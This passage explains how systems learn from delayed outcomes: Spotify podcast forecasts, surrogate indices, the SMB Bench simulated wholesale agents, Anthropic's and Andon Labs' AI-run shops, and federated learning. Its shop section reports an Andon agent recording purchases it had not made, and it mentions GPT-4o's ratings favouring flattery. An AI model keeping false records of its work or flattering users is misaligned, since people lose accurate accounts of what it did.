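|---|---|---|
| GRPO's group comparison | several attempts at the same task | no |
| Critic | records of many past runs and their results | yes |
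| Step scores from a judge | the record of the run | yes |
| Retries from a chosen step | a restored state and a repeatable verdict | no |
| Self-distillation from a hint | the record and a useful hint | yes |
| Experiential Reinforcement Learning | a second attempt with its own verdict | no |
| Choosing a steering setting | one result per task, preferably soon | yes |

Equal credit by itself doesn't require a reset, since a developer can compare a single live run with the average for all tasks, as Cursor has to do with Composer.

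A team can sometimes turn a late verdict into a repeatable check. Once the engineers understand the March fault, they can write a test that schedules a job for 2:30 a.m. and moves the clock forward. They can then restore the project as it was in autumn, give the agent the original request, and let it try as often as they like, using the new test to set the reward. The test can detect in minutes a fault that first took five months to discover. But this works only for faults that somebody has noticed and explained, and a test can't capture a reviewer's exhaustion or a design that makes every later change a little harder.

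## Podcast recommendations judged by two months of listening

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, but it takes about two months to find out whether they do. Some evidence arrives sooner, because Spotify can see each day whether a new listener returns to the show. It can use these early days as a proxy outcome or, better, use them to forecast listening over the rest of the two months.

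### First listens and lasting habits

Spotify's older system ranked podcasts by the chance that a user would try them. The shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with, according to Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. For a show the user has never heard, they instead use the score

$$P(\text{first listen})\times(1+D)$$

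Here $D$ is the show's *stickiness*, the expected number of days the user returns to it in the two months after the first listen. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a gossip show and would return on one day, and a 6% chance of trying a history show and would return on five. The history show scores 0.36 and the gossip show 0.20, but a system trained on first listens would recommend the gossip show.

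Maystre and colleagues tested the score for a week on a banner on Spotify's home screen. For 63% of users, the recommended show depended on the method. Among these users, the new score led to fewer first listens than the old system, but to 81% more minutes and 32% more days of listening to the recommended show over 60 days.

They then changed the ranking of one row of recommendations for nine weeks. In the eighth week, users with the new ranking listened to 1.7% more podcast minutes across the whole app. This is much smaller than the 81% figure, but unlike that figure, it accounts for listening to other podcasts that the recommended shows replaced.

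Many recommendations affect what a user listens to over two months, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one of them. Maystre and colleagues compare this to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on a person's lifetime health. They credit a recommendation only with later listening to the same show, which reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 in illustrative offline experiments. This ignores indirect effects, such as a bad recommendation that makes someone close the app. The recommendations clearly caused most of the first listens. When Spotify withheld a promotion it had chosen for a user, the user was about ten times less likely to discover the podcast.

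The new score still had a serious weakness with new shows, because Spotify could estimate stickiness only from first listens at least 60 days old. A show released last week had none, so the system gave it a default value. Spotify would therefore recommend new shows for two months without evidence of whether people kept listening to them.

### A forecast that changes every day

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, developed a way to use the evidence as it arrives. The reward is the number of days on which a user returns in the 59 days after the first listen:

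$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{59} z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the user listened on day $k$ and 0 otherwise. The forecast relies on a statistical model of how listening to past shows developed:

$$z_m=q+e_m,\quad\text{with } q\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\Sigma)\text{ and } e_m\sim\text{Normal}(0,V)$$

For a new show, $q$ is the unknown share of listeners who return on each day. One listener's record, $z_m$, differs from $q$ by $e_m$. The average for past shows is $\mu$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how shows differ from each other, and $V$ describes how listeners to the same show differ. Both include correlations between days, such as how strongly a high return rate on day 2 goes with a high one on day 30.

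With a single early measurement, the update of the forecast $f$ reduces to

$$f_{\text{new}}=f_{\text{old}}+\frac{C}{S+N/M}\,(\text{observed}-\text{expected})$$

$S$ is the variance of the early measurement across past shows, and $C$ is the measurement's covariance with the final reward. $N$ is the variance across individual listeners, and $M$ is the number of listeners.

Suppose 20% of a show's listeners normally return the next day, but 30% of a new show's listeners do. Let $S$ be 0.0025, $C$ 0.0375 and $N$ 0.16. With 10 listeners, the forecast rises by only 0.2 days, because a few keen people could easily produce such a result by chance. With 100 listeners it rises by 0.9 days, and with 10,000 by 1.5. The full model updates its forecast in the same way, using every day observed so far. It can combine data from listeners on their second day with data from listeners on their fortieth, much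 as advertising models account for sales that haven't happened yet.

McDonald and colleagues fitted the model to 200 shows from late 2021 and tested it on 200 others from early 2022. The middle half of the shows averaged between 2.6 and 4.6 days of listening per new listener. With enough listeners, the first eight days explained half of the variance between shows, and the first month explained 95%. For a typical new show that turns out to be rather good, the forecast might develop like this:

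| Days observed | Forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 days | 0.6 to 6.4 |
| 8 | 4.6 days | 2.5 to 6.7 |
| 30 | 5.2 days | 4.5 to 5.9 |
| 59 | 5.3 days | known |

The forecasts in the table are invented, but the range widths follow from the published figures if shows' averages are roughly normally distributed. The ranges narrow quickly because people listen most in the first days and those who return early tend to keep returning.

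### Which show to try next

A system that always recommended the show with the highest forecast might never try a new one. McDonald and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random value from each show's range of plausible rewards and recommends the show with the highest draw. Suppose an established show reliably earns 4.5 days, while a new one has a forecast of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The new show gets the higher draw about 25% of the time. If its forecast falls to 2.5 after eight days, with a standard deviation of 1.06, that drops to about 3%. The system therefore tries uncertain shows often and drops the poor ones before their two months are over.

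McDonald and colleagues simulated half a year of recommendations by replaying real listening records. A version that waited for the full reward had to choose without feedback for the first 60 days. Another version used only whether people returned the day after their first listen. It did about as well as the forecasting version for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a few second-rate shows. The forecasting version came closer than either to the performance of an ideal system that gets all 59 days of data immediately.

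In 2025, a follow-up with the same main title by Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues tested a catalogue of 60 shows in which a new show replaced the oldest one every day. Forecasting had less than half the regret of either alternative. The test was very hard for the version that waited for full results, since each show left the catalogue at about the time its first ones arrived. Real podcasts stay available for longer, but a service has the same difficulty with its newest releases.

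The method depends heavily on what it has learned from past shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that knowledge with uninformative starting values, the method did about as badly as waiting. They also proved a limit on regret that shrinks with the remaining uncertainty. If early listening halves the standard deviation of the estimate of a show's reward, the limit halves too. If early listening is uninformative, the limit is the same as for a system that waits.

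Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. Both groups got recommendations based on the chance of a first listen and stickiness, but only one group's stickiness estimates used recent listening. Zhang and colleagues report these changes for each recommendation seen:

| | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | nearly +30% | slightly fewer |
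| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

The gains for recent shows are very large for an A/B test, although the old system was easy to beat on those shows because it gave new shows a default value. Spotify later introduced the method for all users. The test supports the forecasts but provides no evidence about Thompson sampling, because the live system ranked shows by their average forecast and did not deliberately explore.

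### Predicting a late outcome from several early ones

Economists have a similar problem when they judge a job-training programme by its effect on employment many years later. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) restates the method. The index is

$$\mu(S,X)=\mathbb E[Y\mid S,X]$$

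where $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ is the early outcomes and $X$ is what was known about the person beforehand. Researchers estimate this relation from older data in which the late outcome is already known. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment, and estimate the programme's long-term effect as

$$\mathbb E[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{treated}]-\mathbb E[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{untreated}]$$

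Suppose that, in older data, people who had a job after 18 months worked 60% of the time over nine years, and those without one worked 30% of the time. If training raises the share with a job after 18 months from 40% to 50%, the average index rises from 42% to 45%, so the estimated long-term effect is three percentage points.

Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training experiment in California. Researchers could have used employment rates from the first year and a half to estimate the training's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error would also have been 35% smaller than with the observed long-term outcomes, because the index leaves out later variation unrelated to the training.

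The method has three conditions. The treated and untreated people must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Once we know the early outcomes and a person's background, knowing whether that person was treated must not help us predict the late outcome (*surrogacy*). This fails if the training leads to a qualification that helps people find work only in the fifth year, because the early employment figures miss the benefit. The relation between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the old data and the new experiment (*comparability*). A recession between the two periods could change that relation.

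Surrogacy can fail even if the whole effect passes through the early outcomes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden factor may affect both the early and late outcomes. For example, motivated people may find work sooner and keep it longer. The index then includes some of the effect of motivation in the effect of finding work early, so it overestimates the effect of a programme that finds people jobs without making them more motivated.

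### When the proxy improves and users leave

In the worst case, the early signal rises and the late outcome falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose 80% of a podcast app's users who listen in their first week are still subscribers a year later, compared with 40% of those who don't. Half of all users listen in their first week, so 60% stay. The app then sends more notifications, and the share who listen in their first week rises to 54%. The index predicts that 61.6% will stay.

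But the additional listeners opened the app only because it kept sending them notifications, and they are no more likely to stay than before. The notifications also annoy another 2% of users so much that they cancel. Retention therefore falls by 2 points to 58%, while the index predicts a gain of 1.6 points.

When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, the time people spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. This example comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

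Most participants nevertheless thought such reversals were rare. Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. The reversals participants knew of mostly involved content quality, pricing, and games that drove players away by charging them too aggressively. Participants also found that complicated indices seldom beat the simplest proxy, the early effect on the same measure the company cares about later.

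This is useful evidence from people who have run many experiments, but companies rarely run tests long enough to discover a reversal. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, checks of a proxy often have little statistical power.

### Netflix's check against 200 tests

Netflix had enough two-month tests to check the surrogate index directly. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used the first two weeks of each test to predict the effect after two months. The predicted and measured effects led to the same decision about 95% of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit after two months. The index identified 65% of all the changes that had such a benefit.

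The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes had no significant effect. If it refers to decisions about whether to launch, the three percentages imply that only about 10% of changes should have been launched by the two-month standard. A manager who rejected every change would then have agreed with the later decision about 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 changes, a manager following the index would have launched about 62 of the 96 good ones and 17 others.

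The result is still useful because Netflix could decide six weeks earlier and would launch far more good changes than bad ones. Some of the apparent mistakes may also come from noise in the two-month results. But two months is short for a subscription that may last for years.

The alternative to an index is often a cruder proxy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a 2020 paper, compared ways of choosing which *Boston Globe* subscribers to offer discounts. Choosing them by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice. After the first month, however, the surrogate index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

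Companies can reduce the problem of hidden factors by learning the relation from past experiments instead of from differences between users. In the notification example, earlier tests of notifications would have shown that this kind of extra listening didn't make people stay. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix used 123 past tests to justify a new proxy metric and had since calculated it for 257 tests. Few companies have run that many suitable experiments, but relying on ordinary user data is riskier. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora in which statistical methods based on such data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects and sometimes got the direction wrong.

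### What happens when a system maximises the proxy

A proxy that works for judging an occasional change can fail when a system searches for whatever scores highest on it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new podcasts bring an unusually large share of listeners back the next day. Ninety-five do so because they are good. The other five end their first episode on a cliffhanger, and people leave once they have heard the answer. A show picked at random from the 100 has a 95% chance of being good. But if the five cliffhanger shows have the highest return rates, a system that recommends only the top five will recommend no good shows.

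Producers can make the problem worse if they learn that next-day returns lead to more recommendations, because more of them will split their first episode in two. The recommender will then have changed the relation it was trained on: a high return rate will predict less later listening than it did in the old data, which breaks the comparability condition.

Spotify's simulations show a mild version of the first problem. The second-day proxy helped the system find better shows at first, but as the system concentrated on the highest scorers, it got stuck on a few inferior ones. No producers reacted in the simulation, so imperfect selection was enough to cause the problem.

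Tests on live platforms provide further, though less direct, evidence. Sigerson and colleagues report that Facebook removed some of the quality terms, including those that held back clickbait, from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube found the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months. Both tests changed which content the rankings favoured, but neither varied how hard the system optimised. They do show that a ranking can raise short-term engagement by promoting content that later drives people away, much as thumbs-up votes favoured flattery in GPT-4o.

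A company that trains only on second-day returns never finds out that listeners later dropped a cliffhanger show. Spotify's daily forecasts offer some protection against this error. The show would get a high forecast after two days, but the forecast would fall over the following week as listeners failed to return. After two months, the final reward replaces the forecast, so a wrong forecast for one show doesn't last.

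Days of listening are still a proxy for whether people are glad they listened, and Spotify's forecasts can't correct for a poor choice of proxy. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment for checking a proxy. To run one, a company has to keep some users on the old version for months, and by the time the result arrives, the company may already have replaced the version it was testing.

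## A simulated wholesale business judged after 90 days

Spotify can average the listening of thousands of people who try the same show, but a company that lets an AI agent do its purchasing gets one profit figure at the end of the quarter, after hundreds of orders that affected each other. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates such a business in a benchmark called SMB Bench, which can return to any morning of the quarter and run the rest again with different decisions.

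### The buyer's day

The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler with 18 to 20 perishable products. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six *accounts*, which are restaurants and caterers that order in advance. At 5 a.m. each day the agent starts a new conversation, with no memory except the notes it saved earlier. It can search the business's records, compare suppliers' offers, place orders and write more notes. It can also switch on *cover* for an account. If goods are then missing from that account's order, the business automatically buys them at a local market.

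The simulator runs the rest of the day. Trucks arrive, accounts get their deliveries, shoppers buy for 16 hours, and old stock loses value or spoils. After 90 days, the agent's score is the change in the value of the business, including its stock. Deductions for lost customers and unsellable stock keep an agent from improving its score by neglecting customers or overbuying in the last week.

Some of the agent's mistakes leave no record. If shoppers want 18 kg of tomatoes but the shop has only 9 kg, the sales record shows 9 kg. The lost sales are a *censored outcome*, one that exists but that nobody recorded. An agent that orders whatever it sold the day before will order 9 kg again, and the next day's sales will seem to confirm the order. The records do show how many hours $h$ each product was out of stock, so the agent can estimate

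$$\text{demand}\approx\text{amount sold}\times\frac{16}{16-h}$$

With 9 kg sold and the shelf empty for 8 of the 16 hours, estimated demand is 18 kg. This assumes that shoppers arrive evenly through the day, and the method doesn't work when the shelf was empty from the start.

Short deliveries reduce sales over the following weeks. An account that receives 10% less than it ordered for three weeks cuts its orders by about two-thirds. The agent can prevent this by buying the missing goods locally, but they cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price. If a restaurant pays $14 for a case that normally costs the agent $10, buying the case locally for $25 loses $11 today but may keep a customer worth far more. It also uses cash the agent needs for next week's wholesale orders, and if those are too small, the agent will have to buy even more goods locally.

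### Matched quarters

Each of six simulated businesses comes in three versions: a normal quarter, a customer-loss quarter and a supplier-shock quarter. Accounts react to short deliveries in the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters but not in the normal one. In the supplier-shock quarter, the cheapest supplier also starts delivering late and cancelling orders from Day 21. The agent sees exactly the same information on the first morning of all three, so if it protects its accounts more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, it must be responding to something that happened during the quarter. If it protects them equally in both, it is acting from habit, even if the habit is sensible.

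Bansal and colleagues kept a delayed effect only if ignoring it cost at least 0.25% of normal revenue in four of the six businesses. They dropped four others, including a sudden fall in shelf life. They fitted the simulation to public data and consulted wholesalers, but used no company's private records.

### Three models beat a fixed rule

Sixteen models ran 859 quarters in total. These are some of the average profits:

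| | All quarters | Normal | Customer-loss and supplier-shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$7,749 | +$10,145 | +$6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$7,703 | +$9,346 | +$6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$7,275 | +$12,545 | +$4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | +$6,412 | +$10,051 | +$4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +$907 | +$9,401 | −$3,340 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | +$5,711 | −$9,939 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

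A scripted expert, a program that follows experienced wholesalers' practices, earned $10,795. A solver that knew the future earned $16,923.

Only three models beat the fixed rule, which buys from the cheapest supplier and keeps a day and a half of stock in reserve. The rule also adjusts past sales figures for times when items were out of stock. The scripted expert covers every account from the first day. Both programs start with knowledge that the models had to work out or already have, so they indicate what that knowledge is worth but don't measure learning.

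The three leads are also small. In the quarters where customers or suppliers changed, Astra's lead is barely distinguishable from chance and Fable 5.2's isn't distinguishable at all. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched the rule in normal quarters but lost money in the others, so most of its weakness was in handling the delayed effects.

### Noticing, attributing and acting

For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues compared the agents' notes with their orders. All nine bought less than the fixed rule, by 5 to 42% in weight. Agents wrote down a demand forecast in 136 cases, and in 107 of those they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. Astra noted that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row and planned a modest increase, but broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

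Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote in their notes that they needed more stock in 50 cases after weeks with many empty shelves, but they increased orders in only 8 of them. Replaying those episodes with the orders they had called for but not placed improved the quarter's result by 1.3 to 2.7% of sales.

Attributing a fall in orders to short deliveries is harder, because the two can be weeks apart. The nine models ran 323 quarters in which accounts reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of these (21.4%), the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had reduced later orders. In 12 (3.7%), it also covered all six accounts within three days of writing this. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never covered all six accounts within three days. In one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on Day 33 and did not switch on cover until Day 71.

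These percentages probably understate how well the agents did. An agent that covered every account on the first morning had no losses to explain and no cover to add, yet its quarter still counts among the 323. The written reasoning is also an incomplete record, because outsiders see only summaries of it for most commercial models. In 91 cases where Astra's or Sol's notes explained why it had held back an order, the summary left out the explanation.

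Comparing matched quarters avoids some of these problems. Agents changed their cover policy partway through 20% of the quarters with reactive accounts, but also in 11% of normal quarters. Between Day 14 and Day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of account products it covered by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 26 points in normal ones, so the first increase doesn't show that it learned from losing customers. None of the nine models had a clearly larger increase in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, although some may have learned before Day 14.

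An agent that never varies its behaviour has little to learn from. In both the normal and the customer-loss versions of one business, Grok 4.7 wrote that it had no evidence that shortfalls reduced future orders and would leave cover off until it had some. This did no harm in the normal quarter, but in the customer-loss quarter, orders from unprotected accounts fell to between 11% and 20% of what they would have been.

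One run of Gemini 4 Argon did better because of an accidental experiment. The agent had covered two accounts on Day 2 and left four exposed. By Day 10 the exposed accounts had roughly halved their orders, while the covered ones ordered as much as before. The agent therefore covered the other four that morning. The two accounts covered earlier served as a control group, so a general fall in demand was an unlikely explanation.

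### Two failed attempts at training

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train openly available Qwen models to do the job better. They trained on Businesses 1 to 4, chose methods using Business 5, and kept Business 6 for a single final test.

The earliest attempt rewarded individual morning decisions about how many onions to buy. The daily scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell. The daily reward ignored several effects of an order on the rest of the business. Products on the same truck share a delivery fee, today's stock affects tomorrow's waste, and cash spent on onions can't pay for cover. Some early versions ordered so much that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter. The daily reward was a proxy with no established link to the quarter's profit, unlike a surrogate index.

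Copying successful agents also failed. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs on the training businesses. The model became much better at predicting the recorded actions, but when it took over a business on Day 60, 17 of 24 attempts ended early because of errors such as malformed commands, and none beat the original run. This is probably because the archive contained the agents' actions but not the private reasoning they had used to keep track of the situation.

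### Learning from restored mornings

The method that worked better takes its starting points from the archive. The trainer picks a morning between Day 60 and Day 85 of a recorded quarter, then replays all the earlier decisions to restore the business exactly as it was. The model being trained, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, plays the rest of the quarter four times, each time with the same shoppers and supplier problems that the original agent faced.

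An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it finishes properly with more profit than the original agent made, and 0 otherwise. If $R$ is this reward and $\bar R$ is the average for the four attempts, the credit is

$$A=\frac{R-\bar R}{\bar R}$$

When one attempt in four wins, it gets +3 and the others get −1. As in GRPO, four equal results contribute nothing. Here are four attempts from Day 60 of a supplier-shock quarter, in which the original agent lost $3,632:

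| Ordered on Days 60–62 | Goods missing from later deliveries | Profit for the quarter | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,364 kg | 19 kg | −$2,725 | +1 |
| 956 kg | 30 kg | −$2,883 | +1 |
| 667 kg | 110 kg | −$3,725 | −1 |
| 642 kg | 60 kg | −$3,737 | −1 |

All four attempts lost money, but larger early orders led to smaller losses. Everything the model wrote during an attempt, over 5 to 30 mornings, gets the same credit. The training does not use the methods that developers of coding agents use to credit single steps.

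Using profit in dollars as the reward worked badly, although it preserves more information than a one-bit reward. An attempt that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000, so when one of four attempts crashed, the other three looked excellent by comparison, even if they had made over $3,000 less than the original agent. The share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69% over four updates, while with the one-bit reward it was 94%. The two training methods also differed in how they calculated credit, so the type of reward may not explain the whole difference.

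### The unseen business

Training took only 64 attempts in four updates and cost about $600. On Business 6, the trained and untrained models each ran 12 quarters with the same instructions:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter it switched cover off again | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses over $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

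The model was already good at detecting hidden demand, and training barely changed that. Training mainly helped it stick to a decision. In the untrained model's worst quarter, one account placed a normal order for onions after a short delivery. The model treated this as proof that shortfalls were harmless and switched cover off 31 times in two days. Deliveries that quarter fell short by 441 kg, and the final deduction for lost customers was $4,177.

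The gain in profit is uncertain. It averaged $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. By the standard sample-size formula, confirming a gain of this size would require about 55 quarters of data per model, which would take a real wholesaler nearly 14 years for each one.

The researchers' own changes also improved results more than training did. After studying the records of the first four businesses, they told the model to cover every account from the first day and to avoid holding more stock than it could sell at full price. They also added limits to keep runs from stopping early. On Business 5, the new instructions raised the untrained model's average from −$8,599 to +$1,216, and training raised it further to +$2,419. Training helped there only because one untrained run stopped early and was counted as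 a $25,000 loss; among completed quarters, the untrained model did better than the trained one.

The trained model showed another weakness when cover was kept on. On Business 6, it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with Astra's $4,190. About 90% of the model's emergency spending went on goods that a wholesaler had offered in time, at a normal price and on credit. The model held less than a day's stock, although suppliers took 1.3 days on average to deliver. The researchers' rule against holding too much stock is a plausible cause. In 5 of the 12 quarters, the business ran so short of cash that cover failed altogether.

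### Why a real wholesaler can't do this

SMB Bench can restore Day 60 because the simulator stores every decision and controls every random event. A real wholesaler can't reset its business, and by next quarter the weather, prices and customers will be different. Even if it could recreate the starting conditions, running the 64 training attempts one after another would take roughly three years. The benchmark's 859 quarters equal almost 215 years of trading.

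A company could build a simulator from its own records, but the records omit the sales it lost to empty shelves and what an angry restaurant would have ordered after full deliveries. The company would have to guess how customers behave in these cases, and a model trained in the simulator would learn to respond to those guesses. Bansal and colleagues wrote the rules for customer behavior in their simulation, so they could check whether an agent had identified the true cause.

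A real business could repeat the comparison that Gemini 4 Argon made by accident, protecting some accounts and not others and then seeing how their later orders differ. With six accounts the result would be rough, and the business would risk losing the unprotected customers.

### A real shop run by Claude

In spring 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, supplied the goods and stocked the shelves. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could also save notes.

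Claudius lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Some of its feedback was immediate and easy to understand. For example, one employee questioned the 25% staff discount because almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. As in SMB Bench, a correct diagnosis didn't lead to a lasting change.

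Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After studying the failures, staff at the two companies switched to newer Claude models, showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. They also gave it software to track customers and a way to collect payment before ordering. Their evidence came from the shop's accounts, its conversations, and colleagues' repeated attempts to trick it. Nobody trained a model on the shop's results, although Anthropic had mentioned reinforcement learning on business decisions as a longer-term possibility.

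Staff made so many changes that nobody can say how much each one helped. Customer behavior had also changed, as employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, but it had no otherwise identical shop without them for comparison.

After a second agent was added as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. Judged by discounts alone, the chief executive would have looked like a success. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive.

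In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that after six months the vending machine had done so well that "it started to become a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson has an interest in the project, and he gave no figures. Before the conference where he spoke, another Andon agent handled requests from about 25 journalists at *Fortune*. It lost track of several orders and recorded some purchases it hadn't made, and false records like these would make it hard for an agent to learn anything from a delayed outcome.

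Simulated shops are much easier to evaluate than real ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running a vending business with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Market, the company's real shop in San Francisco, gets only one run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founders use what they see there to improve their benchmarks. People therefore do much of the learning there too.

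Andon Market opened in March 2026 with $100,000 and had $61,186 five months later, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026). Petersson attributes the losses partly to decisions by Luna, the Claude agent in charge. The balance is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether rent was deducted from it. The rent was $7,500 a month, according to Observer, or $37,500 over five months, which is almost the whole loss. If the rent came out of the balance, sales roughly covered all other expenses, but if Andon Labs paid it separately, the shop did much worse.

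Luna also had trouble using what it had written down. It had drafted a staff handbook, but the document dropped out of its working memory, and for months Luna made no decision about an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It reviewed the handbook only after an Andon Labs staff member prompted it, and first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal after the same person asked whether the employee was "really the right fit", which Petersson admitted was a leading question.

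## Phone keyboards that pool learning without pooling data

Andon Market is one shop with one slow stream of results. A company that ran the same agent in a thousand shops would get a thousand streams, and the agent in each shop could learn from all of them. But shops differ, so a lesson that is right on average may be wrong for a particular one. Deployments can pool written rules, as the banking agents did with their shared memory, or raw experience, as some robot fleets do. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, pools changes to a model's weights, because what people type is too private to collect in readable form.

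### When pooling helps

Suppose each deployment has $n$ answers with variance $v$, and the true averages differ between deployments with variance $t$. A deployment that uses only its own answers has an expected squared error of $v/n$. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derive the error when $M$ deployments of equal size use one pooled average:

$$\frac{v}{Mn}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,t$$

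The first term is noise, which shrinks as more deployments join. The second is the error from treating different deployments as though they were the same. The pooled average is the better estimate for a single deployment when

$$t<\frac{v}{n}$$

The number of deployments cancels out of this condition. For a support assistant that satisfies 70% of users, $v$ is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With 50 answers per deployment, pooling helps if the standard deviation of the deployments' true satisfaction rates is below about 6.5 percentage points. With 2,000 answers per deployment, it must be below about 1 point. Pooling is therefore most useful when feedback is sparse.

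A site can also mix the two estimates. The best mixture gives the site's own average a weight of $t/(t+v/n)$ and the pooled average the rest. With 100 sites whose true rates differ by 3 points, the typical errors are:

| Answers per site | Own answers only | Pooled average | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.48 points | 3.05 points | 2.79 points |
| 2,000 | 1.02 points | 2.99 points | 0.97 points |

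The site's own average gets 18% of the weight in the first row and 90% in the second. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that some mixture always beats using only one's own data, but a company has to estimate $t$ before it can choose the weights. Their results also cover only averages and linear models, and neural networks are less predictable.

Large deployments also gain little from a single shared model, so the customers with the most feedback may have the least reason to share it. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, two members have 5 data points each and a third has 25. When all three train one model together, the small members' error falls from 2 to 1.55, while the large member's rises from 0.40 to 0.41.

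### Federated averaging

In the original form of *federated learning*, many devices train one model by sending updates to a server and keeping their raw data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term and a method called federated averaging. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the available phones and sends them the model's current weights.
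2. Each phone trains the model on its own data, usually for several small steps.
3. Each phone sends back its new weights.
4. The server averages these weights, counting phones with more data more heavily.

If phone $k$ has $n_k$ examples and the phones in the round have $n$ in total, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. A phone with 300 examples moves it to 0.56, and a phone with 100 examples moves it to 0.46. The new value is 0.75 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.535.

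Because each phone takes several training steps before sending back an update, training needs 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than it would if the phones synchronised after every step. The method relies on all phones starting from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this by averaging two digit-recognition networks. The average performed poorly when the networks had started from different random weights, but better than either network when they had started from the same weights and trained on different data.

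### Hiding one phone among thousands

An update can reveal what somebody typed even though the text stays on the phone. In a simple model with one weight per word, for example, only the weights of the typed words change. *Secure aggregation* hides individual updates from the server. In the basic scheme, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. If Anna's update is 3, Ben's is 5 and their number is 731, the server receives 734 and −726. It can add these to get 8, the sum of the two updates, but it can't work out either update on its own.

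The sum and the finished model can both still leak information. The model might, for example, learn to complete a card number that only one person typed. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one phone can affect the result. Each phone first *clips* its update, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit $C$. The server then adds random noise to the sum. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes noise with a standard deviation of $7C$ and rounds of at least 6,500 phones. In the simplest version, the noise is seven times the most any one phone can contribute to the sum. After the server divides by 6,500, the noise is about 0.1% of $C$ for each weight.

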